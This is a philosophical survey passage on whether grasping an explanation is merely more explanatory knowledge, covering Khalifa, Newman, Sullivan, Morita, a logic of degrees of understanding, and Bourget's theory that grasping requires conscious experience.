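Grasping the parts of an explanation may not be enough to grasp the whole. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that abilities to recognize things don't combine the way concepts do. Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, agrees but rejects Fodor's conclusion that such abilities can't be essential to a concept. Someone who can recognize water and has the concept of a water tank may still be unable to recognize a water tank. Similarly, a student might recognize gravity and the slope's push wherever they occur but not see that together they move the block down the slope. She would also need to be able to recognize how the forces combine.

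That ability is hard to distinguish from inference. On the recognition account, the woman who knows only from an informant that Newton's laws entail Kepler's doesn't grasp the connection because she can't recognize it without help. But to do that, she would have to derive Kepler's laws from Newton's, or at least follow each step of a derivation and see that it was valid. Recognizing the structure of an explanation therefore seems to require many of the inferences on Hills's list. Strevens could still require that the ability to make these inferences come from whatever enables her to think about the structure, but he has worked out that requirement only for properties.

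## The case that grasp is only more explanatory knowledge

Grimm, Hills, de Regt and Strevens each ask what else someone who knows an explanation needs in order to grasp it. On a deflationary account, she needs only to know more about the explanation, or to know it in a better way. In *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?*, Khalifa (2012) argues that earlier ideas about scientific explanation could replace the accounts of Grimm, de Regt, and de Regt and Dieks "without loss".

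### Khalifa's challenge

Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, restates this thesis, which he calls EMU, for "explanatory model of understanding". It holds that the epistemology of scientific explanation, the study of how people come to know explanations and tell good ones from bad, already contains every idea about scientific understanding that matters to philosophy. As a first approximation, someone understands why something happens if and only if she knows, of some explanation, that it explains what happens. Khalifa breaks this down into three pieces of knowledge:

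- that the explaining facts are true;
- that the fact to be explained is true;
- that a certain link between them is the correct explanatory link.

Khalifa thinks this leaves Grimm and de Regt with little to add. Woodward had already said that a good explanation contains answers to what-if questions. So Maria, who can say when a knock will spill the coffee, simply knows more of the explanation than Ben does. De Regt may be right that understanding an argument from laws takes skill in deduction, but Khalifa doubts that anyone needs a theory of understanding to learn this.

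Khalifa doesn't insist that the three conditions are exactly right. He offers them as a foil and challenges anyone who wants a richer account to say what the conditions leave out. This makes the thesis hard to refute, because he can fill any gap a critic finds with anything else from the epistemology of explanation. As Newman complains, that field seems to stretch from theories of meaning to theories of scientific revolutions.

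As a corollary, Khalifa holds that understanding why something is so takes no abilities beyond the reliable cognitive abilities that go into knowing a correct explanation of it. He relies on Pritchard's idea that all knowledge has to come from the knower's own abilities. People know some things through eyesight, for example, and others through skill in inference. To know a correct explanation, a person needs abilities that let them tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. Sometimes this takes a controlled experiment, and sometimes judgment about which explanation is simpler or covers more. Khalifa allows that these may be quite different skills.

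The corollary is ambiguous because there is more than one way to know an explanation. The electrician learns why the house burned down by using what she knows about circuits, while the boy learns it by following the fire chief's words and trusting the right person. If the abilities needed for either way of knowing were enough for understanding, the boy would already have them. Khalifa therefore needs to mean the abilities needed to know an explanation well.

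### The network of explanations

Most events have many correct explanations. In his 2017 book, Khalifa calls these explanations, together with the relations between them, the event's explanatory nexus. He says that, other things being equal, a person understands better why an event happened if she grasps more of its nexus.

In the house fire, the nexus might include damaged insulation, the heat of the wire, dry timber and oxygen. The damaged insulation explains the fire through the heat of the wire, while the dryness of the timber contributes separately. Someone who knew all these factors but couldn't say which worked through which would understand the fire less well. So would someone who thought that oxygen explained it as well as the insulation did. Oxygen is rarely the best explanation of a fire, even though every fire needs it, because it is also present in most places where nothing is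 burning.

Completeness is only part of the account. Khalifa defines grasp as a state that resembles scientific knowledge of some part of the nexus. Scientists consider plausible alternative explanations, compare them by the best available methods and evidence, and let the comparison decide what they believe. Petri Ylikoski's review of the book lists six measures of how closely a person's state resembles this:

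- how many plausible alternatives she has considered;
- how many of them she has compared by scientific criteria;
- how scientific those criteria are;
- how safe her beliefs are from error;
- how accurate they are;
- in how many ways she can use the explanation to achieve scientific goals.

Minimal understanding, at the bottom of the scale, requires having a correct explanation. Khalifa defines ideal understanding, at the top, as understanding that nobody could improve on. The context determines how close to the ideal someone must be for it to be true to say that she "understands". Khalifa says that by the standards of the road he understands why his car moves, since he knows to press the gas pedal, but not by the standards of a repair shop.

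On this account, the electrician understands the fire better than the boy because she knows more of the nexus and has compared the wiring with other possible causes. This explains the difference without appealing to a special act of grasping. It also explains why understanding has so many degrees.

But some of the six measures seem to be about evidence rather than grasp. Suppose two electricians have the same detailed knowledge of how the wiring started the fire, but only one has checked for arson and lightning. The one who checked has better reason to believe the explanation, but it isn't clear that she sees any better how the wiring started the fire. The last measure, like Hills's list, is about what a person can do with an explanation, so Khalifa's deflationary account can include it only if those abilities belong to knowledge.

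Ylikoski objects that Khalifa says little about what explanations are, and even less about how they relate to each other, although his account depends on both. Khalifa wants readers to be able to supply their own theory of explanation, so his account can't be used to decide, for instance, when a simpler explanation is worth some loss of detail.

### Newman's inferential model

Newman wrote a long reply to the 2012 version of the thesis. He accepts the conditions about the two facts but objects to the one about the link. He says it begs the question to assume that knowing the link is knowing a proposition.

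Newman's daughter, who has memorized why airplanes stay up, knows that the difference in air pressure is the link. His philosophy students can do more, since they recognize the same principle in birds and hang-gliders and deny that it keeps cars on the road. They do this by making inferences. Newman argues that making an inference is doing something, not having one more item of knowledge, and he concludes that the students have a kind of know-how. This know-how is more than skill in logic, because the students have to generalize from examples by picking out the properties that matter.

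Newman thinks this leaves Khalifa with a dilemma. If Khalifa allows only propositions, he loses what Hempel called the "insight" that an event fits into a system of laws. If he also allows the students' ability, he needs a theory of that ability, which he said nobody needed. Newman proposes changing one word, so that a person must know *how* the link is correct, and not only *that* it is.

He then offers a theory of the ability. He models the mind as a hierarchy of if-then rules. What he calls ordinary rules represent the content of an explanation. For the airplane, they might be:

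1. If air flows past a wing, it moves faster above the wing than below.
2. If air moves faster above a wing than below, the pressure is greater below.
3. If the pressure is greater below a wing, the wing gets a push upward.

Two rules are coupled when activating one activates the other. Newman calls the rules that couple them inference rules. The mind acquires inference rules by generalizing and specializing. It generalizes when it drops a condition that turns out not to matter, or when it strengthens a rule after meeting more instances. It specializes when it adds an exception, for example that penguins are birds but don't fly. Rules get stronger when they lead to correct predictions and weaker when they don't.

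On this model, a person knows an explanation when she activates ordinary rules that represent it correctly. She understands it when correct inference rules also link those ordinary rules. Newman's daughter stores the three rules separately in memory. In his students, activating the rule about speed activates the rule about pressure, which activates the rule about the push.

### Khalifa's reply

Khalifa first denies that he ever limited the relevant abilities to logic. Designing an experiment isn't deduction, and his corollary allows for it.

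His main reply is that the students know more than the daughter does. They know that a difference in pressure keeps an airplane up, and also that it keeps a hang-glider up. The more a person can explain, the more she understands, so the students' understanding differs from the daughter's in degree.

Newman's case is stronger if the child also memorizes the explanation for hang-gliders. Khalifa doubts that she would then know everything the students know. The students can pick out the properties of the air and the wing that are responsible for the lift, and he sees no reason not to count this as knowledge of a more detailed link. If the child knows only a schematic link, and the students also know a description of how certain properties produce it, then the child and the students know different propositions.

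Khalifa adds that readers who dislike this answer can appeal to abilities instead. In his view, the students' ability is the ability to identify the invariant causes of winged flight, and Woodward and others have already written at length about invariance.

The appeal to a more detailed link is weak, because the child could memorize the details as well. The appeal to abilities is better, but making it concedes much of what Newman wanted. Khalifa says this would be a large concession only if the abilities went beyond those involved in knowing an explanation. The dispute therefore depends on whether inferring the lift from the pressure is part of knowing the explanation. The ambiguity in his corollary matters here, because the inference is part of how a physicist knows the explanation but not part of how the child does.

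Newman and Khalifa also disagree about what the inferential model achieves. Newman says it explains misleading "aha" moments as cases where a person uses an incorrect inference rule that seems correct to her. Khalifa isn't convinced that a theory of understanding has to explain such feelings, but he offers his own account, on which the feeling comes from a person's belief that she knows the explanation and misleads her when that belief is false.

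Newman also claims to explain why things as different as causes, derivations from laws and unifying theories can all be explanatory. In his view, for instance, causal explanations explain because they reflect the coupling of rules about causes. Khalifa compares this to saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He adds that if any correct inference rule were good enough, the length of a flagpole's shadow would explain the pole's height.

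Newman's answer about the flagpole is that the concept of a flagpole activates concepts such as nation and patriotism, which lead us to the people who decided how tall to make it. But association alone can't identify what explains what, since people also associate trees with shade, and a tree's shade doesn't explain its height.

Khalifa ends by describing the inferential model as a friendly elaboration of his own view. That is fair if his view is only that understanding is a topic within the epistemology of explanation, but not if it is that the students differ from the child only in the propositions they know.

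### Knowing more, and knowing related cases

Sliwa holds that someone understands why something is so if and only if she has enough knowledge of why it is so. In the house-fire case, she says that the child understands very little, and that the parent understands better because he knows more about why the house burned down. Palmira explains that, for Sliwa, the amount of knowledge depends on which possibilities a person recognizes and can rule out, and the context determines how much is enough.

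Sliwa illustrates this with Smith, a doctor, and Jones, who isn't one. Both hear that a friend has died of lung cancer, specifically small cell carcinoma. They hear the same words, but Smith can rule out possibilities that Jones lacks the concepts to consider, such as a different type of lung cancer with a different course. So Smith understands better, even though both rely on testimony.

Palmira objects that this leads to an infinite regress. To understand, a person has to rule out the possibilities that matter in her context. Unless she does so by luck, she must know something about the context. But on Sliwa's view, having enough of this knowledge means ruling out further possibilities. Which of those matter depends on a further context, which she must also know something about, and so on.

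The argument fails if people can rule out a possibility without knowing that it matters. An electrician who found no trace of lightning at the house has ruled out lightning by skill rather than luck, whether or not she knows that the insurer is worried about it.

Amber Riaz calls what the better-placed person has "hyper-knowledge". Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, quotes her as saying that someone who fully understands why a judgment is right also knows why slightly different judgments are right in slightly different situations, and why the differences between the situations call for different judgments. On this view, Maria's advantage over Ben is that she knows about many possible spills as well as the actual one.

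It is hard to say how many cases Maria's hyper-knowledge covers. She has probably never thought about a 7.3-newton knock to a cup that is 84 percent full. If she already knows that it would spill the coffee, then "knows" seems to mean only that she could work it out, so hyper-knowledge includes her ability to infer. If she doesn't know it yet, her hyper-knowledge covers only the cases she has considered, and Ben's memorized list might cover more.

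Ben doesn't meet Riaz's last requirement, because Ben's list doesn't tell him why one cup spilled and another didn't. To meet it, he would have to learn Maria's rule, and then he would no longer need the list. A small amount of general knowledge would give him far more than his hundreds of particular facts, as Wilkenfeld's account of compression predicts, but he would still have to apply the rule.

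Christoph Kelp also explains understanding in terms of knowledge, but he adds that it depends on how well connected that knowledge is. He divides the field into "explanationists", who think that understanding is essentially knowing correct explanations, and "manipulationists", who think that it involves special abilities. On his own account, a person understands a phenomenon ideally when their knowledge of it is complete and as well connected as possible. Knowledge is well connected when a person's beliefs rest on one another in a way that reflects what explains or supports what. Other people understand the phenomenon better the closer they come to this ideal.

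Palmira reports a slightly different definition for understanding-why: a person understands why something is so if and only if she knows enough to ensure, or make highly likely, that she would give a well-founded explanation of it. Palmira calls this an "impure" reduction because it measures the knowledge by what it enables the person to do and leaves open whether some of it is know-how. The requirement that knowledge be well connected is impure in a similar way, since two people could believe the same propositions while only one believes the conclusion *because* she believes the premises.

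### Sullivan's argument against know-how

Newman argues that understanding includes know-how because it takes abilities, and Hills draws the same connection. Several philosophers conclude that understanding can't be knowledge of facts. Sullivan thinks this inference confuses different kinds of ability. She starts from virtue epistemology, which holds that people know something when they get it right through their own competence. A beginner who makes a vase by tinkering with the clay at random succeeds by luck, so she doesn't have the ability to make vases. Similarly, a driver who guesses correctly that the light is red doesn't know that it is. Knowledge requires an ability that would also have produced the right answer in somewhat different conditions.

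Sullivan then distinguishes three kinds of reliable ability.

| Kind of ability | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | True beliefs, without deliberate judgment | Seeing that a traffic light is red |
| Judgmental | True beliefs, through judgment | Telling reliable informants from unreliable ones |
| Embodied | Success in a task with physical objects | Making a vase on a potter's wheel |

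Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Philosophers have concluded that understanding-why is know-how, and so not knowledge of facts, because it requires abilities.
2. But knowing ordinary facts also requires abilities, both functional and judgmental.
3. The know-how that philosophers contrast with knowledge of facts involves embodied abilities.
4. The abilities that understanding-why requires are all functional or judgmental.
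5. So the fact that understanding-why requires abilities doesn't show that it is know-how, or that it is anything other than knowledge of facts.

Sullivan defends the fourth step by going through Hills's six abilities. Following an explanation means comprehending sentences, which people must also do to learn facts from testimony. Explaining something in one's own words is a way of answering a "why" question, and Sullivan sees no deep difference between that and answering whether something is so. Drawing a conclusion is a matter of judgment, as when a detective decides that a source is trustworthy. Even a long proof is a series of steps, which Sullivan compares to counting to ten. A child who knows which number follows each of the others can also work out that 6 comes before 7.

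Sullivan argues that the remaining abilities, those for handling similar cases, are nothing new, because any reliable ability has to work when conditions vary a little. In her version of the house fire, old 9-volt batteries sparked in a cardboard box. If the homeowner can work out that these batteries caused the fire, he can also work out that AA batteries wouldn't have caused it, and that newspapers would have burned just as well as cardboard.

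The argument does show that calling understanding an "ability" can't settle whether it is a kind of knowledge. People have to do a lot in order to know anything, so the fact that Maria can *do* things doesn't show that she has more than knowledge.

The third step is more doubtful. People ordinarily say that someone can know how to solve a crossword or plan a chess attack, though neither takes skill with physical objects. If there is intellectual know-how, understanding might be an example of it, even though it is nothing like pottery. Sullivan also says her argument doesn't rule out that grasping is a different attitude from believing, or that its object is something other than a proposition. Her argument removes one reason for thinking that grasp goes beyond knowledge, but it doesn't show that grasp is only knowledge.

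### Whether knowing the cause is enough

Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, objects that Sullivan conflates the abilities people use to gain knowledge with the abilities they have once they understand. Suppose Alice has read in a good chemistry textbook that ammonia molecules are polar because they are shaped like a pyramid. A polar molecule has a slight negative charge on one side and a slight positive charge on the other. Alice's ability to tell a reliable textbook from an unreliable one made this knowledge possible. It would also work in similar cases, such as learning from the same book that water molecules are bent. But it doesn't enable her to infer from this shape that water is polar.

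This is a good objection to what Sullivan says about similar cases. A reliable ability has to work in similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on the ability. For the ability to choose textbooks, they are other claims in good textbooks, while for the ability Hills has in mind, they are other molecules. Sullivan's homeowner can handle both kinds of case because he already understands how batteries start fires.

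Hu defends the deflationary position differently in a 2019 paper on whether knowledge of causes is sufficient for understanding. He argues that even simple causal knowledge involves answering what-if questions. In an example that Morita quotes, a child pushes a toy car and says that it is moving because she pushed it. Hu says she doesn't know that her push is the cause if she has no idea what would have happened without it. She must also be able to say that the car would still have moved if she hadn't been humming, since otherwise she couldn't rule out the humming as the cause.

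Morita replies that the child can answer these questions because she already has the concept of a cause, not because of anything she has learned about this car. The reply seems right about the first question, because anyone who knows what "cause" means can answer it. In any case, Hu's argument doesn't establish much. Ben, too, can say there would have been no spill without the knock, but he has no idea what a softer knock would have done. Hu concedes that knowing the cause isn't enough for "a sophisticated understanding".

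Alice's case is less of a problem for Sliwa, who can say that Alice doesn't know enough. In ammonia, each hydrogen atom shares a pair of electrons with the nitrogen atom, and the nitrogen pulls those electrons toward itself. Because the molecule is a pyramid, these pulls add up to a charge on one side. In a flat molecule with three identical bonds at equal angles, such as boron trifluoride, the pulls cancel out. Someone who knows this can probably work out that a bent molecule such as water will be polar. So this new ability may come simply from more knowledge and an ordinary capacity to reason.

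### What the tortoise wouldn't infer

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, from 1895, tests whether the capacity to reason could itself be more knowledge of the same kind. Achilles and the tortoise discuss a triangle, starting with three sentences:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
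- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept another sentence, (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles adds (D), that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. The tortoise accepts D as well, and they could continue like this forever.

The usual moral is that the step from premises to conclusion can't be just one more premise. This moral counts against Khalifa's suggestion that the students merely know a more detailed link. Strevens's woman has only an informant's word that Newton's laws entail Kepler's. She could accept every step of the derivation on trust, as Grimm's student does with the proof, and still not see how the conclusion follows. If knowing an explanation means only accepting true propositions on good grounds, then however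 many she accepts, she may still not grasp the explanation.

Unlike the tortoise, who doesn't accept the conclusion, she firmly believes Kepler's laws. But she doesn't believe them on the basis of Newton's, so she lacks a connection between beliefs she already has. Kelp requires this connection when he says that knowledge should be well connected. He can therefore explain what is wrong with her state in terms of knowledge, without adding another proposition.

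Carroll's tortoise also doesn't show that understanding requires more than knowledge does. Someone who never drew conclusions would know very little. She couldn't learn from wet streets, for example, that it had rained. So Carroll's point applies to knowledge in general, and Khalifa's corollary about abilities can accommodate it.

A deflationist might therefore say that we all share the ability to infer, and that differences in grasp come from differences in what we know. This explanation fits Smith and Jones, who both reason perfectly well, but it fits Newman's logic students less well. Some of them don't see why "if A, then not B" follows from "not both A and B". A teacher could add to their knowledge by showing them that the two sentences have the same truth value in every row of a truth table, but they would still have to see that this makes the sentences equivalent.

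The claim that grasp is only more explanatory knowledge is therefore false if it means that grasp is only a larger stock of known propositions. It may be true if a person's knowledge also includes the way her beliefs depend on one another and her ability to draw conclusions from them. But then the deflationary account is much closer to Hills's than it first appears, since both make reliable inference part of grasp.

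### Understanding in formal logic

Epistemic logic studies statements about what people know. It represents a person's knowledge by the possible situations, or worlds, that she can't rule out. She knows a statement if it is true in all of them. Earlier logics of "knowing why" add explanations to this model. She knows why a forest burned only if the same explanation holds in all of these worlds. If lightning explains the fire in some of them and a campfire explains it in others, she knows that the forest burned but not why.

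An earlier logic of understanding required two explanations, one of the fact and another of why the first explains it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, replaces this requirement with a scale from minimal to ideal understanding, following Khalifa's. Each explanation has a grade, and a person understands at level *n* why a statement is true if the same explanation, of grade *n* or higher, is available to her in every world she can't rule out. The first level is minimal understanding, which Wei equates with knowing why, and the second represents ordinary understanding. Ideal understanding means reaching every finite level.

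In this logic, one person understands why something is so better than another does if she reaches a higher level and the other at least knows that it is so. Nobody can understand it better than someone who has ideal understanding. For example, a child might understand why the earth orbits the sun at level 1, a student at level 2 and a researcher at level 4, while a bystander who knows only that it does is at level 0.

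This definition favors the deflationary side. It covers which explanations a person has, how good they are and what she can rule out, but doesn't require an ability to explain or infer, or an experience of grasping. Wei insists that understanding takes more than knowing, and contrasts ordinary understanding even with knowing why. But in the logic, a person moves from knowing why (level 1) to ordinary understanding (level 2) by having a higher-grade explanation. Khalifa could describe this as having better explanatory knowledge.

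However, the logic can't show that inference is nothing extra, because it assumes that people draw certain conclusions automatically. One of its axioms is that anyone who knows one thing, and knows that it implies another, also knows the second. A similar axiom applies to understanding at each level. Carroll's tortoise, which accepts A and B and accepts that they imply Z but doesn't accept Z, couldn't exist in any of Wei's models. Many epistemic logics make this idealization, but here it excludes the cases that cause trouble for the deflationary account.

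These models can represent Strevens's woman, who knows that Newton's laws imply Kepler's but doesn't understand why, because no explanation of why they do is available to her. Wei treats availability as a basic notion, so the logic doesn't define what makes an explanation available to someone, and the same explanation can be available to one person and not to another. Khalifa could say that an explanation is available to someone who knows it well enough, and Hills could say that it is available to someone who can use it.

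## The case that grasp requires conscious experience

A person can know an explanation well, as Khalifa requires, and be able to use it, as Hills requires, without having any particular experience. Bourget thinks that such a person may still fail to grasp it, because to grasp something is to have it in phenomenal consciousness. His first long argument for this, the 2017 paper *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, is about grasping propositions, which are what people think when they think that something is so. He hopes that other kinds of grasping, including grasping explanations, will turn out to consist in grasping propositions.

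### Believing something before grasping it

Bourget begins with people who come to grasp something they already believed. Jane has smoked for more than fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. Then a colleague who also smokes learns that he has lung cancer, and Jane quits for good. The news shouldn't change her estimate of her own risk, which comes from data about millions of people, and she already expected some of the smokers she knew to get cancer. Bourget's explanation is that she already believed smoking was bad for her and now grasped it.

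His second example is his own experience of learning at school that the sun's volume is about 1.3 million times the earth's. He had no trouble believing this, but he began to grasp it only when he pictured an apple seed next to a basketball.

In the third case, someone checks every step of a proof, and knows from a person she trusts that the conclusion follows, but doesn't see how it follows until she has gone through the steps many times. McSweeney gives Georg Cantor's diagonal argument as an example of a proof that brings grasp. One version shows that no list, even an infinite one, contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list, we can build a new sequence that differs from the first sequence in its first digit, from the second sequence in its second digit, and so on, so the new sequence can't be on the list. A student might accept each step and still think we could complete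 the list by adding the missing sequence. Eventually she sees that the same construction works on the longer list.

The fourth case is Frank Jackson's Mary, the expert on color who has lived in a black-and-white room. In Bourget's version, she can't imagine colors. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, but she grasps this only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Knut Nordby, a real scientist who was completely color-blind, described himself similarly. He had learned the physics of color and the physiology of the eye, and wrote that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours".

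Bourget also gives examples of things that hardly anyone can grasp, such as the shape of a four-dimensional cube or the sun's volume in cubic kilometers, about 1.412 × 10¹⁸. He can calculate with this number, but he says that what goes through his mind would be the same if it were ten times as large.

Conscious experience seems to matter in these cases. Mary gains an experience when her grasp improves, and nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube. Bourget therefore proposes that a person occurrently grasps a proposition when she has a conscious experience with that proposition as its content. On the main alternative, the inferential theory, a thought is a grasp of its content to the extent that it has the right inferential connections to the person's other mental states. Bourget counts the step from a belief to an intention as an inference, because otherwise the inferential theory couldn't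 explain what changed in Jane, who could always list the dangers.

### How many inferences are enough

Bourget's first argument against the inferential theory is that nobody can say how much inference it takes. Suppose that a person's grasp of a proposition is the share of its consequences that she can infer:

grasp = number of consequences she can infer / number of consequences there are

If grasp were measured by the fraction of a proposition's consequences that a person can draw, nobody would grasp anything. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences. For example, if the coffee spilled, then it spilled or today is Tuesday, it spilled or today is Wednesday, and so on. A brain can draw only finitely many of these, whether ten or ten billion, so the fraction it draws approaches zero as more consequences are counted.

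If we instead counted what a person would infer with perfect rationality and unlimited time, everyone would fully grasp whatever they could think, because they could then infer every consequence of it. Bourget sees no plausible idealization between these extremes.

The best reply is to give some inferences more weight than others. If the most important consequence counts for a half, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth and so on, the infinitely many weights add up to 1. Someone who can draw only the first three consequences scores 7/8. Halving the weight each time is arbitrary, but understanding-why has more natural measures, such as how often someone would be right. There are infinitely many possible knocks in a coffee shop, but some are more common than others, so we can weight each by how common it is. In the invented record of 1,000 knocks, Leila's rule gave the right outcome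 940 times and Maria's 990 times.

An inferentialist still has to say which questions matter, and the answer may vary with context, as it does on Wilkenfeld's view. Bourget's theory has a similar gap, because in its later form grasp depends on how closely a person's experiences match what she is thinking about, and he gives no measure of closeness.

### Plenty of inference without grasp

The second argument is that someone can draw any number of conclusions from a claim without grasping it. From the sun's volume in cubic kilometers, Bourget can infer that its radius is more than 100,000 kilometers, that it is bigger than his house and that it would make a bad tennis ball. He still doesn't think he grasps how big the sun is. A color-blind scientist could likewise draw more conclusions about colors than most people who see them.

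But people can differ in how quickly and readily they draw inferences, as well as in how many they can draw. To get the ratio of the widths from the ratio of the volumes, they have to take the cube root of 1.3 million, which is about 109. Few people do this when they read the figure. With the basketball and the seed in view, they can see roughly how many seeds would fit across the ball. (To match a basketball about 24 centimeters across, the seed should be about 2 millimeters across, which is smaller than most apple seeds.) Someone who knew only the figure would probably do badly if she had to pick out a correctly scaled drawing at a glance. So the model may have given Bourget a new ability that his list of easy conclusions doesn't cover.

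An astronomer can also do more than Bourget can with the sun's volume in cubic kilometers. If a textbook misprinted 10¹⁸ as 10¹⁹, she might notice immediately, because the sun's radius would then be about 1.5 million kilometers instead of 0.7 million. It would be odd to say she grasps the sun's size no better than a child who has copied down the number.

Bourget would probably answer that she is only good with symbols. He points out that 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious but that the same equation in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is not. If we grasped the numbers themselves, he argues, the notation wouldn't matter. He says the difference arises because the decimal rules are easier to apply in this case. An inferentialist can accept this explanation and conclude that people grasp an equation better in a notation that makes it easier to reason about.

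The reply works best for the proof. Before the student sees how Cantor's argument works, she thinks adding the missing sequence would complete the list, and afterwards she can say why it wouldn't. That seems to be a large change in inferential ability, although Bourget claims that none of his cases of newly acquired grasp involves one.

### What Mary gains

Mary's case is harder for inferentialists, because she could already reason about colors as well as anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, the argument based on her case is meant to show that conscious experience involves non-physical properties. Bourget doesn't need that conclusion. Many physicalists say that when Mary sees red she comes to know an old fact in a new way, and he suggests that this new way is grasping it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*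 identifies nine controversial assumptions in the original argument, including that Mary gains information and not just an ability or acquaintance with something, but Bourget needs to assume only that she was missing something.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary was missing a set of abilities. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) argues that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognize it. Zakeri and Ghasemi, in *The Ability Hypothesis*, quote his claim that philosophers who think Mary learns a fact have confused knowing how with knowing that. If Lewis is right, Mary's grasp could improve because her abilities improve.

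*Why the ability hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that Mary can acquire the abilities only by first learning what red is like. She can imagine red because she knows what it is like, so her knowledge can't consist in being able to imagine it.

Even if Lewis is right, his view doesn't help explain grasp without appealing to consciousness. Imagining red is a conscious experience, so a person who can imagine it is disposed to have experiences of red. Bourget explains lasting grasp in nearly the same way. Recognition doesn't require experience, since a device could do it. But Mary could already recognize red things in her room with an instrument that measures wavelengths, so on Strevens's account she seems to have had a firm grasp of redness all along.

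Before her release, she did not know how red looks. Whether this was a gap in her grasp of the tomato depends on what colors are. If redness is a way of reflecting light, she knew its nature and was missing something only about human vision. If its nature can be known only through experience, as Nordby seems to have assumed, she was also missing something about the tomato. Hu replies that her release lets her answer new what-if questions, but this doesn't settle the matter, since those questions are about how things look.

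### Grasp with hardly any inference

Bourget's third argument is that, conversely, someone can grasp a thing without being able to make many inferences about it. He says that someone looking at a sheet of paper grasps its shape perfectly just by seeing it. Yet she might not be able to tell that two identical triangles would make up the same shape, or whether it has a larger area than a certain circle. If she were bad enough at logic, she might not even infer that the shape is identical to itself. Bourget adds Lipton's orrery as another example, on the ground that someone who could reason extensively about how the orrery works would be able to say something about it.

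Inferentialists can agree that a person who sees a shape needn't know any geometry, but normally she can do a great deal with what she sees. She can trace the outline with a finger, pick the shape out from a row of others and tell whether the paper will fit into an envelope. If she could do none of this, it would be much less clear that she grasped the shape rather than merely saw it. The orrery example supports Bourget even less, since a person can draw conclusions that she can't put into words.

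Bourget's later paper, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, considers a more extreme case, a beaver that has a conscious experience of a complicated proposition but can't reason about it at all. Many people would deny that the beaver grasps the proposition. Bourget compares the beaver to a person who has a revelation so absorbing that for a moment she can't think of anything else. He says he has no inclination to deny that she grasps what the revelation presents to her.

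He also says that intuitions about far-fetched cases don't matter. He uses "grasping" as the name of a natural kind, meaning whatever feature unites a set of realistic examples, just as zoologists use "fish" for a kind that excludes whales, however much they look like fish. This policy is reasonable, but it applies equally to the far-fetched case of a person who sees a rectangle and can't infer that it is identical to itself. In realistic cases, people who have the experience can usually reason with it too, so the examples alone don't show whether they are united by the experience or by the ability to reason with it.

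### Whether grasp can explain better reasoning

The fourth argument is that the inferential theory makes a good explanation circular. It seems informative to say that Jane quit smoking because she finally grasped that it was bad for her. But if grasping this partly consists in being disposed to form intentions that fit the belief, the explanation is that she became disposed to act on her belief because she became disposed to act on it.

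A general disposition can still explain a particular act. When Maria says that the same knock from a fist would have spilled the coffee, adding that she can answer such questions in general is informative because it rules out a lucky guess. Similarly, saying that Jane grasped the danger would distinguish her from someone who quit because cigarettes had become too expensive. It wouldn't explain how she acquired her new disposition, but her colleague's diagnosis does.

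Bourget could insist that something in Jane's mind must connect the diagnosis with the disposition. That is plausible, but the connection needn't be conscious. His argument supports the idea that abilities come from grasp, which Hills's comparison with holding a ball also suggests, but an unconscious mental model could produce those abilities just as well as an experience could.

Fear alone could also explain why the diagnosis changed Jane's behavior. Bourget grants that an emotion can change someone's behavior without improving her grasp, but he stipulates that Jane isn't such a case. He makes a similar stipulation about her beliefs. Real smokers may accept the statistics and still expect to be lucky, and a colleague's cancer may change that expectation. If it does, their beliefs have changed, so the example no longer shows a change in grasp alone.

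Bourget has a better answer about charity, where photographs of a few people in need move donors more than statistics about millions do. Sympathy can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't tell us why the photographs arouse sympathy and the statistics don't. Bourget thinks the photographs let donors grasp what they show. An inferentialist might say instead that people pay more attention to a vivid picture and keep remembering it. Either way, the photographs don't help anyone grasp how many people are poor, since they show only a few.

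In the later paper, Bourget makes emotion a part of grasp. Annie loves animals and knows what happens in slaughterhouses, but she eats meat until she visits one and feels miserable on behalf of the cows. Their misery is part of what she considers when she thinks about eating meat, and she comes to experience it by feeling something similar. This is a good reply to the charge that she is merely upset. But it applies only when feelings are part of what a person is trying to grasp, so it doesn't cover cases like grasping why a gas has a certain pressure.

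### Experientialism

Many people would object that we experience colors, sounds and pains, not propositions. Bourget replies that we also experience things as people, as dangerous or as causes, and that there is something it is like to think. He adds that we may fail to notice most of our conscious thoughts, because noticing and reporting an experience requires memory, attention and language that having the experience doesn't.

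Bourget distinguishes experiencing a proposition from having a feeling of understanding, which lets him explain how people can be wrong about whether they grasp something. They can have the feeling when they grasp nothing, and they can experience a proposition without noticing. But allowing for unnoticed experience makes his theory harder to test. If a mathematician reports that nothing relevant was in her consciousness when she saw that a proof worked, Bourget can say that she had the experience and didn't notice it.

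In 2017, Bourget held that occurrent grasp doesn't come in degrees. On that view, someone who looks at the basketball and the seed fully grasps a vaguer proposition, perhaps that one thing is enormously larger than another, rather than partly grasping that the sun is 1.3 million times as large as the earth. In the later paper, he accepts partial grasp and calls his view experientialism. On this view, a thought is a grasp of its content to the extent that it consists of experiences, or dispositions to have experiences, of close versions of all the constituents of that content. Something is a constituent of a proposition if nobody could experience the proposition without also experiencing that thing.

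For example, a twelve-year-old called Tara looks at a scale drawing and thinks that the sun is *this much* larger than the earth. The drawing gives her an experience of roughly the right ratio, and that experience gives "this much" its content. She has no experience of the sun or the earth as such, so her grasp is incomplete, but it is better than when she had only the number.

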